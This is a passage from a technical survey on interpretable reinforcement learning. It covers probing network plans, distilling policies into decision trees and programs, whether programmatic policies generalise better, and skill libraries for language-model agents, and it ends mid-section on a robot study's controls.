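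The map changes while the network runs. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaces routes that turn out not to work. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search from both ends. When they gave the network extra time before its first move, the plans improved. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the network's ability to solve more levels with extra time.

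To test whether the plans guide behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a longer one. They then altered the network's activations so that its internal map showed the longer route. The network often took that route, so its moves depend at least partly on the plan.

The behavioural theorem would not have established this, because Sokoban violates one of its assumptions (a box pushed into a corner can never come out) and the network has only one goal. Probes also have limits. Each new network needs new probes, and Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance which concepts the network might use. Those concepts were unusually easy to locate because the network's activations matched the squares of the board. A robot policy that works from camera images has no such grid.

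### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Researchers can also search for concepts that people do not yet have, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

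Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations. To find candidates, they compared continuations that AlphaZero's search preferred with ones that it rejected. If $h^+$ denotes the activations in a preferred line and $h^-$ those in a rejected one, they looked for a direction with few non-zero entries such that

$$v \cdot h^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot h^-$$

in as many cases as possible. Such a direction separates good plans from bad ones, but it may reflect something trivial or something that every strong player knows. The researchers therefore applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. It also had to be novel, meaning that it captured patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games.

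Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect or to rule out that some of the improvement came from practice with this kind of puzzle. The players learned from examples, without a definition. A direction in activation space has no name, and any description of it is a person's interpretation of the positions associated with it. The study does show that people can learn something from a network before anyone has put it into words.

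### Which parts of competence become explicit?

The table applies the five properties of explicit competence to the three approaches.

| | World model from behaviour | Probes and interventions | Concepts from AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | yes, if the environment is small | one chosen fact at a time | through examples only |
| Execute | only with a separate planner | no | only by whoever has learned them |
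| Check | predictions, against measurements | whether a particular plan is present | whether the concept helps a learner |
| Edit | the model, without changing the policy | the policy, for the moment | not shown |
| Reuse | for other goals in the same environment | no | by a weaker network and by people |

An extracted world model comes closest to something an engineer could work with. Another robot can even use it, if that robot's actions have the same effects. But the model describes the environment and doesn't show how the policy chooses its actions. If the engineer corrects a wrong probability in the model, the original policy still acts as before.

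Interventions, by contrast, change what the policy does, but only while the researcher keeps altering the activations, and they produce nothing that another agent could run. A probe can provide a warning, for example to stop a robot whose internal plan leads through a forbidden area, but it cannot guarantee that the robot will stay out, because the network may act on something the probe does not measure.

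## Can a policy be rewritten as a program, and does the program generalise better?

A program can replace the network altogether, unlike an extracted world model or a probe. If a decision tree, a rule list or a short script controls the robot, an engineer can trace each action to a line of code, change that line and run the result. Some researchers obtain these programs by copying a trained network, while others search directly for one that earns reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 34 papers published up to 2024 that fit a readable substitute to an opaque policy, and 54 from the same period that learn a readable policy from the start.

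### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gripper is above 120 centimetres, and each branch ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which builds such a tree by imitating a trained network:

1. VIPER collects labelled states as DAgger does, with the network as the expert and the latest tree as the learner. In the first round, the network also performs the task.
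2. VIPER draws a sample from the whole collection in which states with costly errors appear more often.
3. A standard tree-building algorithm, CART, fits a tree to the sample.
4. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

DAgger's guarantees require a kind of learning algorithm that does not exist for decision trees, so Bastani and colleagues use the loop as a heuristic, without those guarantees.

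The weighted sampling matters because a small tree cannot copy the network everywhere. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the network, and let $V(s)$ be the expected return if it follows the network from the start. The weight of a state, in the notation of Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who extended the method to several agents in *MAVIPER*, is

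$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For example, suppose two states occur equally often, with two possible actions in each. In the first, the cup stands in the middle of the table, and the arm can approach it from the left (worth 10) or the right (worth 9.9). In the second, the arm holds the cup over the floor and can keep its grip (worth 10) or let go (worth 0). The weights are 0.1 and 10, so the second state appears 100 times as often in the sample. If the tree is too small to get both states right, it will err in the first and lose 0.1. Without the weights, both errors would count the same, and the tree might drop the cup and lose 10.

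Bastani and colleagues justify this with a lemma. The tree's total shortfall in return equals the number of steps multiplied by the average of $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ for its chosen actions in the states it visits. VIPER weights the states before the new tree's actions are known, so it uses the worst action in each state. This can exaggerate a state's importance. If the arm could also knock over the cup in the middle of the table, for a value of 0, the first state would have a weight of 10 too, even if the tree's likely mistake there still lowered the value by only 0.1.

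When a network outputs only action probabilities, without an estimate of future reward, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of $Q$. This gives more weight to states where the network strongly rejects an action, although a network can be confident about a choice that hardly matters.

VIPER does not restrict its trees to a size that people can follow. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that you can always list the tests that led to an action, but nobody can work through a deep tree in their head.

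### A racing controller in a small language

Engineers often write controllers as formulas with a few conditions, and such a program can be much shorter than a tree. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs of this kind to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Their method is Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). Its language has five parts:

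- an instruction that reads a sensor's latest or previous value;
- an instruction that adds up a sensor's recent deviations from a target;
- a controller, which is a weighted sum of the current deviation, the accumulated deviation and the latest change;
- a condition, which compares a weighted sum of sensor readings with zero;
- "if … then … else", which switches between controllers.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, print a sample program, which is equivalent to the following:

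```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

output = 3.97  × (target − engine speed)
       + 0.01  × (sum of recent deviations from target)
       + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)
```

Suppose the engine speed holds steady at 0.42. On the centre line, the first term is $3.97 \times 0.02$, or about 0.08, so the output is positive and the car speeds up. Away from the centre line, the first term is −0.08 and the car slows down. The second term is tiny at first but grows if the deviation persists, and the third damps sudden changes. An engineer can make the car more careful off the centre line by lowering the 0.40.

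NDPS uses a trained network to guide its search for a program. It records the network's actions, generates many candidate program structures, and adjusts the constants in each until the program's outputs resemble the network's. It then picks the candidate that drives best, tries small changes to it, and scores each changed program by its return and its resemblance to the network. As in DAgger, the network also labels the states that the programs reach with the actions it would take there.

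There are too many possible programs to search without further help. Verma and colleagues supplied a sketch, a partly written program that restricts what the search may fill in. Without the sketch or the network's guidance, the search often ran for twelve hours without finding a program that could finish a race. Part of the final controller's competence therefore came from the people who designed the language and the sketch.

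### When the language cannot express the policy

The language chosen for the program may be unable to express the network's behaviour. Researchers call this the representation gap. It often arises because a typical decision tree tests one quantity at a time, while a network can combine several.

For example, suppose a network pushes a cart left whenever its position $x$ and speed $v$ add up to more than 1, with both quantities spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a graph of $x$ against $v$, the boundary is a diagonal line. Tests such as "$x > 0.3$" can only cut the graph along horizontal and vertical lines, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. With $B$ steps, each step misclassifies a triangle of area $1/(2B^2)$, and the total disagreement is

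$$B \times \frac{1}{2B^2} = \frac{1}{2B}$$

Ten steps give 5% disagreement, and reducing it to 0.5% takes 100 steps. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves that with $d$ quantities, each divided into $B$ intervals, the number of small regions such rules must distinguish can grow as $B^{d-1}$. With ten intervals per quantity, that is on the order of 1,000 regions for four quantities and 10 million for eight.

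The performance lost in copying also depends on how well the algorithm fits the tree. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) used VIPER to copy networks trained with PPO into trees with a maximum depth of six. The trees matched the networks at balancing a pole on a cart. They scored lower on DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door (0.55 against the networks' 0.97), and on a simulated moon landing (164 against 283).

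One way to narrow the gap between a network and the program that copies it is to constrain the network during training. PROPEL, the successor to NDPS introduced in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019), keeps the network close to policies that the programming language can express. This limits what the network can learn but makes the learned policy easier to copy.

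### Searching for programs without copying a network

A search can score programs by reward, without imitating a neural network. But a small change to a program, such as replacing "while" with "if", can change its behaviour completely, so the scores give little guidance about which change to try next.

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, addressed this with LEAPS, which arranges programs by what they do. They used Karel, a teaching language for a robot that walks around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The robot can test whether the neighbouring cells are clear and whether there is a marker under it. LEAPS works as follows:

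1. It generates a large set of random programs from the language's grammar.
2. A neural network learns to compress each program into a list of numbers and to reconstruct the program from that list. Extra training objectives place programs with similar behaviour close together.
3. For a new task, LEAPS samples points in this space, turns them into programs and runs them.
4. It samples again near the points whose programs earned the most reward, and repeats.

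LEAPS found programs that climb stairs and escape mazes. It failed to find the nested loops needed to collect markers from a whole field, and produced a fixed list of actions instead. In a task that required adding to the markers in the bottom row, its program did this exactly three times, because the training grids had three such markers on average. So a program can overfit too, though here a reader can see the number three in the code.

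Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, trained a transformer to write Karel programs. It scored higher than LEAPS on four of six tasks and lower on one. The transformer tried 28 to 63 programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and about 30,000, but the transformer's count excludes the 50,000 example programs in its training data.

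State machines suit tasks that repeat the same steps. A state machine has a few modes, each with its own action, and conditions for switching between them. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses one to get a car out of a parking space between two others. In one mode the car drives forwards and steers left, and in another it reverses and steers right. When the car in front is too close, the machine switches to reverse. Once the car can pass the one in front, a third mode straightens it. The same machine can handle a tighter space by switching back and forth more times. Inala and colleagues call this inductive generalisation, the ability to handle any number of repetitions after training on a few.

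They learn the state machine from a teacher that adapts to it. The teacher searches for plain sequences of actions that earn a high return but stay close to what the current machine would do. The learning algorithm then groups the steps of each sequence into modes and searches for the conditions for switching between them. This again deals with the representation gap by adjusting the teacher, since a manoeuvre that fits no simple machine would be useless as an example, however high its return. State machines have trouble with more varied behaviour, so Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined them with programs in *Program Machine Policy*.

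### Turning a mixture of programs into one

Gradient-based training can use experience more efficiently than trial-and-error search, but it needs quantities that change smoothly. An earlier method, π-PRL, therefore trains a mixture of programs, each contributing to the choice of action according to its probability. It also replaces each sharp if-condition with a gradual transition. After training, it keeps only the most probable program.

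Hu and colleagues show how much this last step can cost. If the final mixture gives one program a weight of 60% and another 40%, and the robot's behaviour relied on both, then keeping the first removes 40% of the policy. Their method, DiPRL, penalises uncertainty about the program during training. With $p_i$ as the weight of program $i$, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

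and the discarded weight is at most $1-e^{-H}$. For the 60/40 mixture, $H$ is 0.67 and the limit is 49%. For a 99/1 mixture, $H$ is 0.06 and the limit is about 5%. The penalty starts gently, because settling on a program too early would prevent the training from exploring better ones. The table shows average scores over three training runs.

| Task | π-PRL: mixture | π-PRL: one program | π-PRL: after more training | DiPRL |
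|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Cheetah with hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

In the maze, DiPRL's program still scored lower than the mixture, so gaining readability meant losing some performance. π-PRL's results also varied widely between runs, and three runs are few for such a comparison.

DiPRL's conditions can combine several quantities, which makes some programs remarkably short. To balance a pole on a cart, it found a single test. With $x$ and $v$ for the cart's position and speed, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ for the pole's angle and its rate of change, the program pushes left if

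$$-0.16 - 0.31x - 2.1v - 6.6\theta - 2.3\omega > 0$$

and right otherwise. This program earns the maximum score of 500. It mostly pushes towards the side to which the pole leans, with adjustments for the other three quantities. The language has no loops, however, and Hu and colleagues have yet to test whether people understand these programs better than a network. They also warn that readable code can lead people to trust a policy that nobody has validated.

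### Prolog rules that outperform their network

A program copied from a network can also outperform it. Garrido-Merchán extracts rules in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical statements, and then edits them to raise the return. His main test is a grid with two rooms, where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The grid has only 16,944 reachable states, so a computer can check which action the network selects in every one.

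An algorithm then builds a list of rules that reproduce these actions, and the first rule that applies determines the move. In one of the edited programs, the list begins roughly like this:

1. If a path to the goal exists, take the next step along it.
2. If the agent is standing on the key and the door is closed, pick up the key.
3. If a path to the key exists, take the next step along it.
4. If the agent is next to the door with the key, open the door.
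5. If the agent has the key, take the next step towards the door.

The first rule applies only once the door is open, because until then there is no path to the goal. "Take the next step along it" relies on a search program that Garrido-Merchán wrote by hand, so the rules had to capture only what to do next, not how to get there.

The method improves a rule list by adding, removing or reordering rules, and keeps a change only if the list's exact return rises. In ten of 15 runs with undertrained networks, the copied rules initially did worse than the network. After at most two accepted changes, the rules did better than the network in all 15 runs and reached the best possible return in 14. The remaining run fell just short in the detailed results, although according to the paper's abstract every run reached the optimum.

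Readable rules also made targeted repairs possible. Garrido-Merchán gave three of the faulty lists to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which found that an unnecessary condition left the agent stuck beside the door without the key. Its edits reached the optimum after one or two evaluations per list, compared with 57 to 98 for the random search.

The method did much worse on the pole-balancing task. This task has no objects such as keys and doors for the rules to refer to, and each rule compares one quantity at a time with a threshold. In all 15 runs, the rules scored lower than decision trees from CART and VIPER, by an average of 78.5 and 76.2 points respectively on a scale up to 500.

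These margins are averages over six levels of detail, and the shortest lists probably account for much of the difference. With nine rules, the program agreed with the network on about 90% of states but scored only about 210, because its errors accumulated over hundreds of steps. With about 120 rules, it scored 480, compared with 490 for the network. Garrido-Merchán attributes the deficit to the rule format, because a list, unlike a tree, cannot reuse one test for many branches. He ruled out badly placed thresholds, because choosing them the way a tree would did not help. DiPRL's single test suggests another part of the explanation. The task needs a weighted sum of four quantities, which rules that each test one quantity can only approximate in many small steps.

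### What can be checked

A program makes some requirements easy to check. Suppose the cup robot must never open its gripper above the floor. Each branch of its decision tree applies to a range of positions, so a computer can check whether any branch that ends in "open" includes a position above the floor. This check covers all states, including ones that never occurred in a test. Checking a requirement about consequences, such as that the cup never falls, also requires a model of the dynamics.

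With an exact model, one can also calculate how far a program's return differs from its network's. Let $d(s)$ be the share of time that the network's policy spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. Let $A(s)$ be the gain or loss from taking the network's action in $s$ once and following the program afterwards, compared with following the program throughout. Then

$$J_{\text{network}} - J_{\text{program}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\,A(s)$$

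States where the program and the network agree contribute nothing, and the others are weighted by how much the disagreement matters. VIPER's weights use the same idea, but with the worst action instead of the network's actual one. For the grid with the key, a simpler bound that assumes the worst at every disagreement allows a difference of about 990, although no policy there can earn more than about 1. Garrido-Merchán's detailed calculation gives 0.073 in the program's favour, which is exactly the true difference.

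Such a calculation requires a complete list of states and their transitions, which nobody has for a robot with a camera. The program's conditions are another weak point, because a rule may refer to "the cup" or "the door" and something has to recognise them. Kohler and colleagues note that recent methods assume a deep-learning system that extracts objects from the image. If that system mistakes a bowl for the cup, a proof about the rules does not protect against the error. A proof about the program also does not apply to the network it was copied from, so the engineer has to run the program itself to benefit from the proof.

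### Do programs cope better with new conditions?

Most of these methods were published with evidence that programs generalise better than networks. NDPS programs finished racetracks on which the networks crashed, and some LEAPS programs worked on much larger grids. In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019) learned programs from five or fewer demonstrations in six grid games, and the programs generalised perfectly where image-processing networks failed.

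Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that some of these comparisons had been unfair to the networks, so they revisited the racing, Karel and parking experiments and changed how the networks were trained.

In the racing experiments, they thought the programs might have succeeded because they drove more slowly. The networks' reward depends on the speed $V$, the angle $\theta$ between the car and the track, and the distance $d$ from the centre line:

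$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

The original experiments used $\beta = 1$. Rajabpour and colleagues lowered it to 0.5, which makes the reward more cautious. For a car pointing straight ahead, the reward is $V(\beta - |d|)$, where $V$ is the car's speed and $|d|$ is its distance from the centre. At a distance of 0.6, an extra unit of speed raises the original reward by 0.4 but lowers the cautious reward by 0.1. The table shows lap times in minutes and seconds, and the share of cautious networks that finished each new track.

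| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The percentages include only networks that had learned to finish their training track (13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg). A developer could discard the others before use, but would need more training runs to get a working driver. All three NDPS programs finished the new tracks.

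Speed also does not fully explain the difference in reliability. On G-Track-1, the program was only seven seconds slower than the network that crashed elsewhere, and 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks, yet it was more reliable on new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would fail too if the search optimised them as thoroughly for the training track, but they did not test this.

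In the Karel tasks, a program can test only the cells next to the robot, while the image-processing network received the whole grid, which looks quite different at another size. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local information as the program, plus the network's own previous action. The previous action is necessary because a robot halfway up a staircase can have the same surroundings as one on its way down. The table shows average returns on the training grids, which were 8 or 12 cells wide, and on grids of 100 by 100.

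| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, narrow view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Add to markers in the bottom row | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Mark the four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Collect a field of markers | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

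With the narrow view, the network can learn a rule such as "keep the wall on the right", which works at any size. The network matched or beat the program in every task. Its simpler design may also have helped, since a more complex network with memory and a narrow view had done badly in the original study. Where feasible, the new networks trained from every possible starting position, which may have given them more varied practice than the earlier ones.

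Garrido-Merchán's DoorKey results support the same explanation. He trained networks on an 8-by-8 grid and copied them into rules and trees. Some trees could test relations, such as whether the agent faces the key, while others could test only coordinates, such as whether the agent is in column 5 or beyond.

| Policy | 8 × 8 (training) | 6 × 6 | 16 × 16 | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog rules | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 rules |
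| VIPER tree, relations | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 14 leaves |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 387 leaves |
| Original network | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 12,038 parameters |

The coordinate trees are also programs, but they failed completely on the new grids, where column 5 no longer means the same thing. The original network did as well as the rules on every grid, so these rules made the policy readable but not more general. Similarly, the object-based Atari agents resisted colour changes because of their inputs.

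The result for parking was less clear. The parking space was 12.0 to 13.5 units long in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. The state machines' success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in the test, while the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. The state machines had a far smaller generalisation gap, but the networks scored slightly higher in the test, and neither did well there.

One advantage of the programs is not visible in the average. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 training cases, and apparently the same two solved all 100 test cases. Six of the 15 networks solved every training case, but none solved every test case. A developer who kept only the policies that solved every training case would therefore have found two reliable programs and no reliable networks. Two successes are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with a correct loop carrying over to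 tighter spaces.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should look for the advantage of programs in tasks that require something hard for networks to learn, such as keeping an orderly list of places still to explore. They built mazes with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall no longer works. A network with memory scored 0.09 on 20-by-20 grids and 0.11 on 100-by-100 grids. FunSearch, which uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the better versions, scored 1.00 on both.

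The winning program uses breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. As Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge, the method assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, which a robot exploring a real maze cannot do. Their program avoids this problem by reading the positions of all the walls and the goal and planning the route before the first move. The network apparently received only the narrow view, so the two were solving different problems. A fair comparison would give the map to both or to neither. The result also comes from a single run, and the language model had presumably seen breadth-first search many times in its training data.

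## Can agents turn their own successes into skills that work elsewhere?

A program that replaces a whole policy has to cover every situation that might arise. After completing a task, a language-model agent can instead save a short procedure, such as one for gripping a bowl by its rim, and reuse it in later tasks. People can read the resulting library of procedures and other agents can run them, but several studies from 2026 found that a library can also make an agent perform worse.

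### What makes a procedure a skill

Reinforcement learning has a standard definition of a reusable skill, the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option has three parts:

$$o = (I,\ \pi_o,\ \beta)$$

$I$ is the set of states in which the skill may start, $\pi_o$ is the policy that acts while the skill runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the skill stops in state $s$. For the cup robot, "grip the cup" may start whenever the gripper is empty and the cup is within reach. Its policy moves the arm and closes the fingers, and the skill stops when the fingers hold the cup or the cup has fallen over.

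An agent can choose among options in the same way as it chooses among single actions. If an option starts in state $s$ and ends $k$ steps later in state $s_k$, its value is

$$Q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^k V(s_k)\big]$$

where $V(s_k)$ is the expected return from then on. Putting the cup on the shelf might take 200 motor commands but only four choices of skill: reach, grip, lift and place. If each choice has a 1% chance of being wrong, a run of four has no wrong choice 96% of the time, compared with 13% for a run of 200. This leaves out errors inside the skills, so the agent benefits only if each skill works reliably where it is called.

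In code, the starting states become a check at the top of a function, the policy becomes its body, and the stopping rule determines when it returns. To work on more than one object, the function also needs the object as a parameter, so "grip the cup" becomes "grip(object)".

### From successful attempts to working code

Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, is an early example of a language model with a skill library. It saved one JavaScript function for each task it completed. Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-DISCO*, point out that this fills a library with near-duplicates. Their own method looks for patterns that many successful attempts share:

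1. A language model rewrites each successful attempt as a short program, with loops and conditions, and replaces specific objects with variables.
2. It cuts the program into pieces that each achieve a sub-goal, such as finding an object or heating it.
3. It groups pieces with the same structure and keeps the groups that occur in many attempts.
4. It writes a specification for each group: a name, parameters, what must be true beforehand and what should be true afterwards.
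5. It turns the specification into Python code and tests the code on tasks set aside for this purpose. It rewrites code that fails and discards it after a set number of retries.

In one of their examples, an agent opens two drawers, checks a desk and a bed, and takes a book. In another attempt, it checks two shelves and two drawers and takes a mug. The two sequences have different lengths and share few actions, but both fit the same procedure:

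```
repeat:
    go to the next place
    if it can be opened, open it
    look for the object
until the object is found
take the object
```

The finished skills appear in the agent's prompt as names with short descriptions, and the agent decides at each turn whether to call one or take an ordinary action.

Guo and colleagues built one library for ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and one for WebArena, a set of realistic websites. GPT-4o wrote both libraries, and other models then used them unchanged. The table shows the share of held-out tasks that some of the models completed without and with the library.

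| Model | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% → 99.3% | 23.9% → 29.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% → 94.8% | 18.0% → 18.0% |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% → 98.5% | 32.5% → 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% → 98.5% | 21.2% → 23.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% → 91.0% | 10.1% → 18.7% |

With the skill library, GPT-4o completed four more of the 134 ALFWorld household tasks. The two small Qwen models gained far more, and one of them did better with the library than GPT-4o did without it. The gains on the websites were smaller, and 21.5% of skill calls there ended in an error, compared with none in ALFWorld. These tests only covered transfer to rooms absent from the training tasks but in the same simulator, and to new tasks on the same collection of websites where the skills were learned.

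The ALFWorld library contained only five skills. When Guo and colleagues skipped the grouping and wrote skills from each successful attempt separately, they got 43, and GPT-4o's success rate fell to 53.0%, far below the 96.3% it achieved with no skills. The agent often picked the wrong one of several similar skills. Turning the procedures into code mattered much less than grouping the attempts. With the same procedures as plain text, the agent completed 97.0% of tasks, although it had to keep the full text in its prompt.

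The method assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. It also learns only from successes, so it has little to learn from in domains where agents rarely succeed.

### Skills written as instructions

Many agents store skills as documents, usually named SKILL.md, that the model reads before it starts work. In *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes such documents from failures as well as successes. An agent first attempts a set of tasks. Separate copies of the model then examine one attempt each and propose changes to the document. A copy that examines a failure can open the files involved, compare them with the correct answer and test a fix. If it cannot explain the failure, it proposes nothing. Finally, the model merges the proposals in several rounds, keeping advice that recurs and dropping advice that fits only one case.

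For spreadsheets, the recurring advice included recalculating formulas after changing a cell, checking that the right cells had changed, and deleting rows in an order that does not corrupt the rest. Ni and colleagues started with a skill written by people at Anthropic and revised it using attempts by either a larger or a smaller Qwen model. They then gave each resulting document to both models without retraining them. The table shows success rates on held-out spreadsheet tasks and on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables that was not used to write the skills.

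| Skill document | Larger model: spreadsheets | Larger model: table questions | Smaller model: spreadsheets | Smaller model: table questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 21.5% | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| Written by people | 48.3% | 74.7% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Revised from the larger model's attempts | 69.8% | 79.2% | 30.8% | 15.7% |
| Revised from the smaller model's attempts | 55.0% | 77.3% | 29.7% | 51.2% |

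The human-written document helped the larger model a lot but halved the smaller model's success rate on spreadsheets, so a skill's value depends on which model uses it. Both revised documents helped both models, including the model whose attempts were not used in the revision.

The paper's most striking result, a gain of 57.7 points on table questions, should be read with caution. The larger model's score rose from 23.7% to 81.4% with a skill that the smaller model had developed from a weak draft, using only its own failures. But the human-written spreadsheet skill had already raised the larger model's score from 21.5% to 74.7%, so the model probably already had the ability to answer most of the questions and needed help with handling the files or presenting the answer. Some revisions also lowered scores. When the larger model revised the human-written skill using only its own successes,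 its score on table questions fell by about 10 points.

### Readable skills that predicted little

Researchers can also extract skills from recordings of people or programs using a computer, without an agent that attempts the tasks. Hao and Li (2026), in *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining*, did this with 2,000 synthetic recordings of office work. Their program cut each recording wherever two consecutive actions differed sharply, for instance in type or screen position, and then sorted the segments into eight groups.

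In five of the eight groups, at least 95% of the segments had the same label in the original data. One of these groups consisted entirely of document editing (click, select, type, format, save). But the five groups contained only 40% of all segments. Most of the rest fell into two large groups of clicking, typing and scrolling, where the most common label covered 28% of the segments in one and 46% in the other.

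Hao and Li then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to predict the sequence of skills a task requires. The table shows the share of steps the model predicted correctly.

| Test data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Office recordings (source of the skills) | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| WebArena | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 43.5% | 43.3% |

Always guessing the most common skill would have been right 34.9% of the time on the office recordings. So the training barely helped with the old tasks and did not help with new ones. Each figure comes from a single run.

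The skill files themselves may still be useful despite these results. The model had the same skill-oriented prompts before and after training, so the comparison measures the effect of training, not of having a library. The model also only named skills, whereas Guo and colleagues and Ni and colleagues measured how well agents completed tasks using skill files.

The failure probably occurred partly because the program recorded the average and spread of the actions in each segment but not their order. It therefore could not distinguish copying followed by pasting from the reverse. An agent needs the order to carry out the skill, though a person who sees "copy" and "paste" in a group will supply the right order without noticing that it is missing.

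### Skills that disappear after training

A skill library can also be a temporary training aid. *Act More, Decide Less* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses skills to teach a model how many actions to take before checking the result, then removes the skills. Language-model agents usually take one action per turn, which is slow when the next few actions are routine. Reward alone did not teach the models when to pause, because it arrives only at the end of a task. One model went back to one action per turn, and another took five or six at a time and often failed.

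SPACE uses successful attempts to decide where the agent should pause. A language model turns each one into a program that calls shorter routines, such as "go to the fridge, open it, take the apple", and the end of each routine marks a sensible place to stop and look. During training, the agent makes some attempts with the library of routines and some without. The training algorithm replaces every call to a routine with the plain actions it stands for, so the final policy learns to produce those actions directly. It has no access to the library in use.

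On unseen ALFWorld tasks, a small Qwen model trained this way succeeded 96.9% of the time and needed 4.4 turns per task. The best competing method reached 81.3% with 20.9 turns. On ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, a Llama model reached 61.7%, compared with 34.4% for the best alternative.

Most of the improvement over ordinary reward training came from changes other than the skills, including how the algorithm divided credit among the actions. The Llama model succeeded on 65.6% of unseen ALFWorld tasks after ordinary reward training with several actions per turn, 88.3% with the other changes but no skills, and 94.5% with the skills as well. The process also leaves the competence in the network's weights, where nobody can read or edit it as they could in a skill library. Acting for several steps without new observations is also risky if the surroundings can change in the meantime.

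### A robot study with controls

The most extensive test of self-written skills so far is *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint in which language models controlled robot arms in 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. In the main setting, the agent writes a Python program that calls tools for finding objects and moving the arm, runs it, examines what went wrong and revises it. Once time is up, the program runs without the language model. The agent can save useful functions and written notes in a library for the next task.

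An agent's success rate can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. It may simply have had more attempts, a larger budget or a lucky run, or it may have seen the test situation before. Wang and colleagues tried to rule these out as follows:

- To account for repeated attempts, they compared one long session with three short sessions that took the same total time, keeping the best of the three programs.
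- To isolate the library, they ran the same long sessions with and without it.
- To measure luck, they repeated nearly every condition three times from the start, including the construction of the library.
- To prevent familiarity with the test, a separate judge ran each finished program ten times from starting positions that the agent had never seen.

The total advantage of an agent with a library over three short attempts then splits into two parts:

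$$\text{Library} - \text{Best of 3} = (\text{Long session} - \text{Best of 3}) + (\text{Library} - \text{Long session})$$

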